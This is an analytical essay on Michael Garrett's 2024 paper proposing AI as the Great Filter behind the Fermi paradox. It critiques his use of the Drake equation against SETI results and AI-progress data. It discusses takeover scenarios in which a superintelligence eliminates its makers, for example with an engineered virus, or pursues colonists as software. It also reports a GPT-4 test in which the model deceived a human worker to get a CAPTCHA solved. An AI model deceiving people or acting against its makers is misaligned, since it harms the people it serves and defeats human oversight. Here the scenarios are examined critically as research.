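# Michael Garrett's 2024 paper on artificial intelligence as the Great Filter

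## The silent sky and the idea of a filter before 2024

In his 2024 *Acta Astronautica* paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that civilisations typically destroy themselves with artificial intelligence (AI) before they settle other planets. If that happens nearly everywhere, it would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Garrett has directed the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester since 2016. He also works on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and has helped search nearby stars for radio signals and radio survey data for signs of galaxy-spanning civilisations.

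### The Great Silence and the Fermi paradox

In some sixty years, SETI has found no confirmed technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a narrowband radio signal, a laser pulse or waste heat from very large structures. Brin (1983) named this absence in *The Great Silence*. It is puzzling because the Galaxy seems likely to have produced other civilisations. Planets are common, a fair number are rocky and at the right distance from their star for liquid water, and many planetary systems are far older than the Sun's. The apparent conflict between this expectation and the lack of any sign of other civilisations is the Fermi paradox.

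The physicist Enrico Fermi probably gets too much credit for the paradox named after him. He asked some colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, he never published anything on the subject, and he supposed that interstellar travel might not be feasible or that travellers had never found Earth.

The argument came from the astronomer Michael Hart, whose paper *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from the fact that no aliens live here. If one civilisation sent ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and the colonies there sent out ships of their own, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. That time would roughly double if the colonists rested between voyages for as long as each voyage took. The Galaxy is around ten billion years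 old, so the slowness of travel can't explain the absence of aliens unless every other civilisation started travelling within the last couple of million years.

Hart also considered and rejected the idea that technological species destroy themselves in nuclear wars. He thought one or two might, but if ten thousand civilisations had arisen, all of them would have to do so, since a single survivor could fill the Galaxy. He added that nobody had ever suggested a way to test the idea. Both objections apply to Garrett's proposal, which replaces nuclear weapons with AI.

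### The Drake equation

Garrett's paper also leans on a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the 1960s to estimate how many civilisations in the Milky Way could be communicating at any one time:

$$N = R_*\, f_{\text{p}}\, n_{\text{e}}\, f_{\text{l}}\, f_{\text{i}}\, f_{\text{c}}\, L$$

- *N* is the number of communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at one time.
- *R*<sub>*</sub> is the rate at which the Galaxy forms stars.
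- *f*<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- *n*<sub>e</sub> is the average number of planets with conditions suitable for life in each planetary system.
- *f*<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of those planets on which life appears.
- *f*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- *f*<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology capable of interstellar communication. (Garrett writes this one as *f*<sub>t</sub> in his equation and *f*<sub>c</sub> in the text below it.)
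- *L* is the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The first six factors give the number of new communicating civilisations per year. Multiplying that by *L*, the length of time a civilisation keeps communicating, gives the number present at any moment, just as customers per hour times hours per visit gives the number of people in a shop. Astronomers have measured the first three factors reasonably well, but nobody has a good way to measure the biological ones, and *L* is a guess about sociology.

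Garrett's argument is about *L*, the factor in the Drake equation for how long a civilisation stays detectable, which he thinks AI keeps short. A civilisation that thrived but stopped being detectable would end its *L* just as one that died would. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the equation treats the present human stage differently from all the earlier ones. For each earlier stage, it uses the probability that life reaches the next. For a technological civilisation, it uses the time until the civilisation disappears and assumes that it never comes back, so anyone who uses the equation has already allowed for a disaster of some kind.

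### A filter behind or ahead

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space: a suitable star system, something that reproduces (RNA, for example), simple single cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached now, and finally an explosion of colonisation. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps together, and then by the number of stars, should give the number of explosions that astronomers can see. They see none, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes it so hard the Great Filter.

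The filter has to be enormous. Hanson counted roughly nine hard biological steps, then added the chance of getting the right star and planet and the chance that a civilisation doesn't soon destroy itself. He worked out that these eleven hurdles would be enough if each let through about one case in a hundred, or 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> overall. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10<sup>22</sup>, which would leave roughly one success. It also reports that some astronomers at a symposium made the standard objection that there is no paradox to explain because the search has barely begun. That objection is fair for radio signals but much weaker against Hanson, whose last step is an expansion we should have noticed by now, with or without telescopes. Garrett wants to explain both the lack of signals and the lack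 of visible expansion, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

If the hard step lies in the past, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, the filter is early, and humanity has already been lucky enough to pass it. A late filter lies between the present human stage and the colonisation of space, in which case almost every civilisation that gets this far fails. Hanson favoured an early filter. He thought most of it probably lay in biology, because people understand that part least, and he suspected astronomers who blamed social causes of wishful thinking.

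Hanson used the example of a burglar to show why Earth's history can't settle the matter. The burglar has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He almost always runs out of time. In the rare cases where he opens all five, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth normally takes a hundred times as long as the third. Any species able to look back on its own evolution is like the successful burglar, so the time a hard step took is almost no guide to how hard it was.

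Other planets could provide the missing evidence, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) reasoned that if life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started on millions across the Galaxy. The origin of life would then be easy, and some other step would have to be improbable enough to explain the empty sky. Each step found to be easy makes it more likely that the improbable one is still ahead of us. On this view, finding bacteria on Mars would be bad news, and finding a vertebrate fossil would be about the worst discovery anyone could make. If a meteorite had carried microbes from one planet to the other, however, the find would be evidence of only one origin, and we would learn little about how likely life is to start.

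Bostrom also set out what a late filter would have to be like. By the same reasoning as Hart's objection, a danger that kills only most civilisations isn't enough, because the survivors would go on to colonise. That rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which some worlds would escape by luck. It also rules out ordinary collapse, because on planets billions of years older than Earth, a species could fall back into barbarism a thousand times and still have arrived here long ago. Bostrom's best candidate was a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that ruins almost every one that discovers it.

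### How AI became a candidate

People had connected AI with a late filter well before the works that Garrett cites. In September 1996 a correspondent signing as Hara Ra suggested to Hanson on a mailing list that the filter might lie ahead, and that everything could collapse unless AIs were benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996) replied that a filter ahead would leave humanity about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of ever starting a wave of colonisation, and that people should then become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters. He didn't address the point about AI. His 1998 paper lists nuclear war and ecological collapse as candidates for a late filter. Intelligent machines appear there as a source of hope, both as tiny self-reproducing probes that could colonise space and as a means of outliving a ruined biosphere. This is a problem for any AI filter, because a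 machine that replaces its makers might settle the Galaxy itself. In 2008 Bostrom included superintelligent AI "with destructive goals" in a long list of existential risks, but he made no special case for it.

Garrett's paper refers to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reports his reasoning that an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, couldn't keep up. In AFP's account Hawking was talking only about humans, but Garrett extends the worry to every technical civilisation.

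Garrett cites two papers together for the proposal that AI is a Great Filter, but one of them, Bennett's *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), doesn't make that proposal. Bennett asked why humans might fail to recognise an alien signal that was reaching them all along. One of the two reasons given is that understanding a message depends on shared experiences and drives, so humans might not be inclined even to notice signals from a creature with very different ones.

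Bennett's other reason is compression. A compression program finds patterns in data and replaces them with shorter descriptions. Once no patterns are left, the data looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder. A civilisation that wanted to transmit efficiently would send compressed messages, and a radio astronomer on Earth would take them for static. Bennett applied the same idea to AI, arguing that a superintelligent system would probably also represent the world in a highly compressed form, because compression goes with accurate prediction. Its reasons for acting might therefore be unreadable to humans too. He concluded that keeping such a system under control might mean deliberately impairing it.

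Bennett explains the Fermi paradox by suggesting that compressed messages resemble noise, not that civilizations die out. The AI half of his paper is about a problem of control on Earth. Garrett's sentence therefore fits the paper poorly. The mismatch may come from an editing error, since the reference list in Garrett's preprint uses the numbers 18 to 20 twice and assigns 18 to both Bennett and an AI textbook. To support the resemblance to noise, Bennett cites Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan's *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016), but that paper presents a statistical measure that efficiently detects structure in compressed strings. A message compressed by practical methods, short of the theoretical limit, might therefore still be distinguishable from noise.

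The other paper, Mark Bailey's *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), is a real precursor. Bailey, who chaired the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the US National Intelligence University, wrote it for American intelligence officers. He argues mainly by elimination, starting with natural disasters. He notes that survivors underestimate how common catastrophes are, because nobody is left to study the ones that killed everybody. If a catastrophe had an even chance of striking and only one species in ten survived it, just 9% of the species still around would find it in their past. This ought to make natural disasters more plausible as filters, since they would be more common than the record suggests, yet Bailey draws the opposite conclusion. A 2019 estimate does support his conclusion. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the yearly chance of human extinction from all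 natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even the higher figure gives a chance of under 1.5% over two centuries, which is far too low for a late filter that acts quickly.

Among human-made dangers, Bailey sets climate change aside because it is slow enough for a species to respond. He also sets aside nuclear weapons because they are hard to build, deterrence restrains their owners, and humanity has lived with them for decades. He is more concerned about technologies that are harder to control, above all AI. He starts from the "second species argument", which says that advanced AI would amount to a second intelligent species on the planet, and cites the extinction of the Neanderthals. He then borrows two theses from Bostrom. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an intelligent machine need not share human goals. The second is that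 agents with very different goals will still tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, which puts them in competition with whoever holds those resources now. As a sign that such behaviour had already begun, Bailey points to a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have impaired vision.

This makes a reasonable case that AI is dangerous, but a much weaker one that it stops virtually every civilisation, as Bostrom's standard requires. Bailey concedes that no astrobiological evidence supports that stronger claim. He says it would help to discover an artificial intelligence in space with no trace of the biological species that built it. He also suggests that one civilisation's AI might move through the cosmos and extinguish any biological rivals that reveal themselves. A single failure would then be enough to silence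 a galaxy, but this scenario also requires an expanding machine power that nobody has noticed. He advises governments to consider a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research.

Garrett adopted Bailey's basic proposal but little of his reasoning. Bailey had written out the Drake equation without assigning a value to *L*. He had also quoted a crowd forecast from the website Metaculus, with a median date of 2032 for human-level AI, but he never compared that date with the time a species would need to settle a second planet. Garrett's argument begins with that comparison.

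## Garrett's argument that AI arrives before settlement of other planets

Garrett compares the pace of AI with the pace of spaceflight in the middle of a very short paper. The manuscript is numbered IAC-23-A4.2.3, from the 2023 International Astronautical Congress. Garrett posted it on arXiv on 1 April 2024 and published it that June in *Acta Astronautica*, volume 219, pages 731 to 735. The paper is conceptual and includes no simulations or new observations. Garrett uses the way technology is developing on Earth to infer how it probably develops elsewhere, then asks whether the result fits astronomers' failure to detect other civilizations.

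He never sets the argument out as a list, but it comes down to this:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way.
2. All of them develop AI early in their technical history, and later artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far surpasses the intelligence of its makers.
3. AI endangers any civilisation that lives on a single planet.
4. Building a self-sustaining settlement on another planet takes longer than building ASI.
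5. So almost all civilisations collapse before they have a second home.

Garrett assumes without argument that other civilisations exist and that they all build AI. He does argue that AI is dangerous and that settlement is slow. He writes that AI could start a nuclear war and that an artificial superintelligence could kill its makers. He then concludes that almost every civilisation collapses, without explaining why these possible disasters would happen to nearly all of them.

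### War, or an ASI that removes its makers

Garrett describes two different ways AI could end a civilisation. One is war, which could come long before anything superintelligent exists. Rival groups would turn AI into weapons, and machines that make military decisions at great speed could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, for example into global thermonuclear war. In an article for The Conversation, he said he expects people to let this happen because they already voluntarily hand power to capable systems that do useful work faster, and because governments are reluctant to regulate something that gives them a strategic advantage. He cited Gaza as a recent demonstration of that advantage.

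A nuclear war of this kind would also destroy the AI, leaving nobody to colonise other planets, which would help explain the Great Silence. But it would have to kill everyone, because even a few survivors would have millions of years to rebuild, as Bostrom argues about ordinary collapse. Faster decisions make a nuclear war easier to start, but they don't make the warheads deadlier, and Garrett gives no other reason to expect such wars to leave no survivors.

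An artificial superintelligence (ASI) could also eliminate its makers on purpose. Garrett thinks ordinary AI may need a biological civilisation to keep it running, but he finds it hard to imagine that an ASI would need one. AI would develop too fast for any system of oversight after the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point at which it surpasses human intelligence and capability. An ASI optimising for computational efficiency might treat living beings as a nuisance because they take up a lot of energy and space, and get rid of them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

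A reader commenting on *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a Centauri Dreams blog post about the paper, objected that an ASI would have no reason to destroy its makers. Garrett suggests only one motive, and it is weak. Bailey gave a better one, competition for resources, which he took from Bostrom. Such competition is a reason to expect conflict, but it doesn't show that the makers would lose nearly every time. An ASI that won might also settle the Galaxy itself.

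Garrett also considers whether people might survive by merging with machines. Brain-computer interfaces could benefit their users, but he can't see what an AI would gain in the long run from a partner that needs complicated maintenance, thinks slowly, declines quickly and does badly in harsh environments. This is a fair point about an ASI that already exists and is free to choose, but it is less convincing about the years before that, when people would still be deciding how to build the machines and whether to merge with them.

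### AI and spaceflight in late 2026

Garrett expected ASI to come before settlement of other planets, mostly for theoretical reasons. AI depends on computation and information, so its development speeds up as data and processing power grow, and he thought it could in theory improve itself with almost no physical constraints. Space travel is constrained by limited energy and materials and by a deadly environment. Settlers would also face unsolved problems of medicine, behaviour, supply and government. He thought the singularity might be only a few decades away, and his article for The Conversation gave 2040 as the estimated date for ASI. A self-sustaining settlement would take many decades, possibly centuries.

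Garrett overstated AI's freedom from physical limits, since AI companies need enormous quantities of chips and electricity. But AI does advance faster than space settlement, and the gap has widened since he wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

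Most of these are software tasks, and the longest have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The trend itself looks robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

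Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling every 3.6 months, these gaps amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also found that the lengths for real work were growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the true delay could be much longer, but it would have to reach decades to threaten Garrett's claim that AI arrives before settlement of other planets.

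METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After seeing this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Such a system would not yet be an ASI, but companies would use it to work on building one.

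Plans for space have also become more ambitious, but they are starting from a much earlier stage. NASA (2026) will send the four astronauts of its Artemis III mission only as far as low Earth orbit in 2027, to test systems for later Moon landings. It hopes to land people on the Moon in 2028, as CBS News reported in *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. It also wants a Moon base for astronauts by 2032, and has announced up to $10 billion in contracts to launch and deliver cargo, according to Dinner (2026), in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*. A base that depends on deliveries from Earth would not be the refuge Garrett's argument requires. To survive the end of civilization on Earth, a settlement would have to make its own air, food, medicines and spare parts indefinitely.

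Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, promises settlement of other planets much sooner than anyone else does. In July 2026 he spoke of landing people on Mars within five years, building a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten and sending thousands of people to Mars within ten to twelve, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. He also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within a decade, a figure he admitted was outrageous, given that only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

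Musk's schedules tend to slip. Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) reported in February that SpaceX was putting Mars behind the Moon after repeated postponements. Doménech's *The dark side of Starship's success* (2026) reported that by October the company was using its Starship rocket mainly to expand its satellite internet network and to put AI data centres in orbit, ahead of returning people to the Moon. Garrett had warned that the race to develop AI might crowd out the slower work of settling other planets, and at SpaceX the two now compete for the use of Starship.

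Garrett was very probably right that, in Earth's case, AI arrives before settlement of other planets. Even if Musk kept to his dates, the lunar city would be finished around 2036, nine years after the forecasters' date for a superhuman AI researcher.

Being right about the order isn't enough, because the danger also needs time to do its work. Suppose that a civilisation without a second home faces a constant yearly chance *r* of destruction by AI, and that the gap between dangerous AI and settlement lasts *G* years. The share of civilisations that get through is

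$$S = (1 - r)^G$$

If the annual risk of destruction, *r*, is 1% and a century passes between the arrival of AI and the settlement of other planets, about 37% of civilisations survive, which is far too many for a Great Filter. The risk would have to be nearly 7% a year for only one in a thousand to survive the century, or about 29% a year if the gap were twenty years. Garrett gives no figure for *r*.

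The gap between the arrival of AI and the settlement of other planets might well be short, because AI could help to close it. Garrett calls AI a likely key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires. Paul Gilster, who wrote the post on Centauri Dreams, wondered whether it might even solve the problem of interstellar propulsion. If a friendly or obedient ASI could build a Mars settlement in twenty years, wars would have to break out at an extraordinary rate to stop nearly every civilization from settling another planet. A short gap therefore leaves Garrett relying mostly on the possibility that an ASI kills its makers within months of its creation, which would not need a long one.

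### From one planet to all of them

Garrett expects the same mismatch between AI and spaceflight to occur in every emerging technical civilisation. He also thinks it "probable" that all of them will badly misjudge what AI will do to them, because the pace of change is unprecedented. Gilster found the word "probable" to be "soaked in our own outlook".

Part of the generalisation holds up well. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and on any planet it takes far more energy to lift a body into space than to move a symbol around a circuit. A species that can build rockets will probably find computers useful for flying them. But the length of AI's head start depends on local conditions. A planet with weaker gravity is easier to leave, and a civilisation with a second habitable world close by would have an easier journey and a better reason to make it.

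Whether AI arrives before settlement also depends on a species' choices. People walked on the Moon in 1969, when AI was in its infancy, and Garrett writes in The Conversation that the goal of becoming multiplanetary has lain dormant since Apollo. Budgets and politics were much of the reason. A species that had kept spending at the Apollo rate for another sixty years might have settled a second world before it built its first chatbot. Perhaps few species would do so, but by Hart's reasoning a single one could have filled the Galaxy by now.

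Humans have built AI before settling another planet, so Earth is one example of that order of events. It isn't yet an example of the outcome, because AI hasn't destroyed humanity and humanity hasn't yet lived alongside an ASI. A weaker claim, that most civilisations run into serious trouble with AI, would be much easier to defend and might help to explain a shortage of radio signals, but it wouldn't explain why nobody has spread across the Galaxy.

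### Would settlers be safe from AI?

Garrett believes that AI becomes much less of a threat once a civilisation lives on several worlds. If one of them fell to a badly aligned AI, others might survive and could immediately learn from the failure. Researchers could also study advanced AI on remote planets or outposts without risking everyone.

This protects well against some of what he fears. A nuclear war on Earth needn't reach Mars, and neither need a virus if the settlers stop incoming ships in time. It protects much less well against an ASI that is trying to kill the settlers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is said to have made this point to Musk at SpaceX. In the *New York Times* account retold by Gizmodo, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work so long as superintelligent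 machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk hadn't thought of this and had no reply, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Gizmodo places the two men's first meeting in 2012. Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work* gives Hassabis's own version, in which he asked Musk "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?" and the date is 2014.

Garrett strengthens the objection himself by describing a post-biological civilisation, made up of machines, as especially well adapted to space. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that machines can withstand far greater acceleration than people, so superintelligent AIs would reach a colony before the colonists did. They might not even need a ship, because they could travel as software by radio, which takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. A settlement that depended on computers for its air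 would be very vulnerable to hostile software.

The test sites have a similar weakness. Garrett wants the worlds to be isolated enough that a disaster on one can't spread, yet in close enough contact that the others learn from it immediately. But the AI could spread through the same channels that carry the lesson. Distance would still delay its spread, and an ASI might not pursue a few thousand people across the Solar System, but their safety would then depend on its indifference to them.

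By Garrett's own reasoning, the settlements and their test sites would come after the ASI they are supposed to guard against. A civilisation could have them ready in time only if it sped up settlement enormously or held back AI.

### Regulation that may be impossible

In the abstract, Garrett calls for both rapid regulation of AI and progress towards a multiplanetary society. In the conclusion, he calls only for regulation, writing that the urgency of comprehensive global rules "cannot be overstated" and that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may depend on them. Just before the conclusion, he judges regulation "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve".

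His reasons for that judgement are mostly familiar. Countries have different economic and social priorities, and some would be tempted to bend any rules they signed. The technology will probably advance faster than the law. AI research is hard to inspect because it takes place in almost every field and in a great many places. In The Conversation he added that even if every country obeyed strict rules, rogue organisations would be difficult to control.

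It isn't foolish to try regulating AI, but Garrett's call for regulation is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is the Great Filter. People on Earth started asking for rules well before ASI existed, and there is no obvious reason why other species wouldn't have done the same. If AI stops virtually every civilisation, it must also have stopped those that tried to regulate it, so regulation would have failed almost everywhere in the Galaxy. If regulation works reasonably often, plenty of civilisations survive, and AI no longer explains why we haven't detected any.

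Garrett doesn't give a reason to think humans are unusual, and we would need one to expect them to do better than other civilisations. He thinks the others probably acted too late because they misjudged the danger, and he could answer that humanity has the Great Silence as a warning. But any civilisation with radio telescopes could have observed a similar silence, drawn his conclusion and called for regulation.

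The better reply is to argue for regulation without relying on aliens. Weapons that escalate a war too quickly for anyone to intervene would be dangerous whether or not other civilisations exist, and so would an ASI with no use for people. Governments therefore have just as much reason to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons if they ignore the Fermi paradox. Argued this way, regulation is no longer presumed to fail, though it still faces ordinary objections. For example, the Centauri Dreams reader who expected AIs to reach the colonies first also worried that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few organisations that are already very powerful.

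## The estimate of 100 to 200 years and what failed searches can show

Garrett puts a number on his argument with the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors together as about 0.1, which means that the Galaxy gains one habitable planet every ten years. He sets the product of the three biological and social factors at another 0.1, so that one habitable planet in ten eventually produces a civilisation with radio. That gives

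$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

If civilisations stay detectable for 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy contains one or two of them at any time, and it isn't surprising that astronomers have heard nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but only one of its three inputs is based on measurements.

### Where the two factors of 0.1 come from

The astronomical figure comes from Prantzos (2020), *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. The Galaxy has formed about eight stars a year on average. Prantzos counts one in ten as suitable, because a star must be small enough to shine for billions of years and large enough for its habitable planets to orbit at a safe distance. About 20% of such stars seem to have a planet of roughly Earth's size in roughly Earth's orbit. Multiplying these gives 0.16 such planets a year, or roughly 0.1. Prantzos calls the 20% rather optimistic, but he leaves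 out red dwarfs, and including them would raise the number of planets 10 to 20 times. An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about biology.

Garrett says that astronomers often assume a value of about 0.1 for the biological figure, while biologists assume one many orders of magnitude smaller. He cites Tsumura's *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020), which lists thirteen published values or limits for the product of the three factors. Only four are 0.1 or more, and those date from 1963 to 1975. The lowest is below 10<sup>-40</sup>. In 1965 Drake put the product at about 1, but in a 1992 book he put it at one in 10,000.

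Tsumura also makes a new estimate, but only for the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence. He used the fossil record of marine animals to estimate that all life on Earth had about a 0.15% chance of dying out in any three million years, which leaves about a 15% chance of surviving some four billion years. He then assumed that life always becomes intelligent if it survives long enough. Even with that generous assumption, the other two factors would have to multiply to about two thirds to reach Garrett's 0.1, so life would have to start on most habitable planets and most intelligent species would have to build radios.

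Garrett has a good reason to choose optimistic values. If civilisations arise often, the Galaxy's silence is harder to explain, and his explanation can't rest on an assumption that biology makes them rare. But the calculation shows only that short lifetimes would be enough to explain the silence if civilisations are common, and it gives no reason to think that they are.

### What the 100 to 200 years measure

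Garrett bases the value of *L* on the scenario itself. He reasons that if AI has to destroy civilisations before they can settle other planets, their communicating lifetime must be about 100 to 200 years, but he doesn't show how he gets those figures. The range is roughly the century or so that humans have used radio plus the few decades he allows before AI surpasses human intelligence. Because the equation assumes a short lifetime, the small *N* it produces isn't evidence for one.

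In Garrett's paper, *L* is the number of years a civilisation's communications are detectable, starting with radio. People often misread the paper as saying that civilisations last 200 years after AI arrives, and Garrett adds to the confusion by also calling *L* the longevity of a technical civilisation. If Earth became detectable around the 1930s, when powerful transmitters were spreading, an *L* of 100 years would end in the 2030s and an *L* of 200 years around 2130. Prantzos warns against the similar mistake of treating *L* as a civilisation's total lifetime when *N* counts only the civilisations that are communicating.

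Garrett estimates a "typical" lifetime, but the Drake equation needs the average, which a few survivors can raise enormously. Suppose that 999 civilisations in every 1,000 last 150 years and the other one lasts a million. The typical lifetime is still 150 years, but the average is about 1,150, and *N* rises from 1.5 to more than 11. Most of the civilisations transmitting at any moment would then be the rare survivors. Hart's objection about survivors therefore also applies to Garrett's use of the equation.

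### Silence without AI

The result is extremely sensitive to the biological and social factors. This table keeps Prantzos's 0.1 habitable planets a year and shows *N* for a few combinations of the other numbers:

| Product of the biological and social factors | *L* = 200 years | *L* = 10,000 years | *L* = 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett's value) | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 |
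| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If the product is one in a million, civilisations can communicate for a million years each and *N* is still only 0.1. Prantzos explains how *N* can be below 1 even though we exist. A new civilisation would appear about every ten million years and last for one million, leaving the Galaxy empty for the other nine. Each would probably live and die without meeting another, which would explain the silence without AI.

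Even if lifetimes really are short, the equation can't show why. A civilisation that ends after 150 years in a nuclear war or an engineered plague contributes exactly as much to *N* as one destroyed by its own AI after the same time. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra also remark that other threats would have the same effect. A civilisation that survives but falls silent after 150 years contributes the same amount too, and in 2025 Garrett reused the calculation for an explanation that doesn't require anyone to die.

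Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object to putting single best guesses into the equation. In their example, nine unknown factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilisations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors sometimes turn out low together.

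They then did the same with realistic ranges for the Drake factors. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain, and they gave its rate a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. The average *N* was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before accounting for any observations, the probability that *N* was below 1 was 52%. Examining 1,000 stars and finding nothing raised this probability only to 53%, while the absence of any settlement of the Galaxy raised it to 99.6%.

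We learn little about lifetimes from either observation. In the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, the median *L* starts at a million years, falls to 860,000 after the search of 1,000 stars, and stays at about a million after the settlement evidence. An empty sky mostly lowers the estimate for the factor we know least about, the origin of life, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

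They say this conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the steps before civilisation fell below seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were extremely uncertain. The figure of fifty orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a biologist might reasonably choose a smaller one, but it would have to be much smaller to fall below seven.

Their starting range for *L* runs from 100 years to 10 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely. That gives Garrett's 100 to 200 years only about a 4% chance. Someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous would start with a higher probability, but that probability would come from what they know about AI, and the silence would have added almost nothing to it.

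### What astronomers have searched

Garrett compares his estimate with the null results of SETI surveys. The first he lists is *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, in which Price, Enriquez and colleagues (2019) observed 1,327 nearby stars with radio telescopes in West Virginia and Australia. They pointed at each star for five minutes, then away for five, and did this three times. They kept only signals that appeared when the telescope pointed at the star and disappeared when it pointed away. More than 51 million signals passed their threshold, but none remained a candidate. From the 882 stars they observed in one frequency band, they concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.45% of stars have a continuous narrowband transmitter strong enough for them to detect. After a later correction, the minimum detectable power is around 10<sup>13</sup> watts, comparable to the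 beam of the old planetary radar at Arecibo.

Searches have grown much larger since then. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, report that an automated survey on the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa has made about 1.2 million usable pointings and adds some 29,000 new stars a month. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, covers more than 70,000 stars and about 100 million signals, all of them human-made. He found that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that his search could detect. To be detected from 20,000 light-years away, a transmitter would have to be more than 2,000 times as powerful as Arecibo's radar and point at Earth all the time.

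If Margot's limit applied to all of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, about six million of these transmitters could still be running today. By Garrett's formula, six million civilisations correspond to an *L* of about 600 million years. Weaker transmitters could be even more common.

The newest large survey, *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026), looked for a different kind of signal, emission spread over a wide band, as most modern human transmissions are. It used nine years of images from the Very Large Array in New Mexico and found 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source. Fifty of the stars were of kinds already known to emit radio waves naturally, and the last source turned out not to be at its star. Further measurements of the images produced about as many detections as expected by chance.

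For the median star, Croft could rule out steady emission above about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> watts per hertz. He cites Garrett's estimate that Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz, so a copy of Earth around one of these stars would be about a million times too faint to detect.

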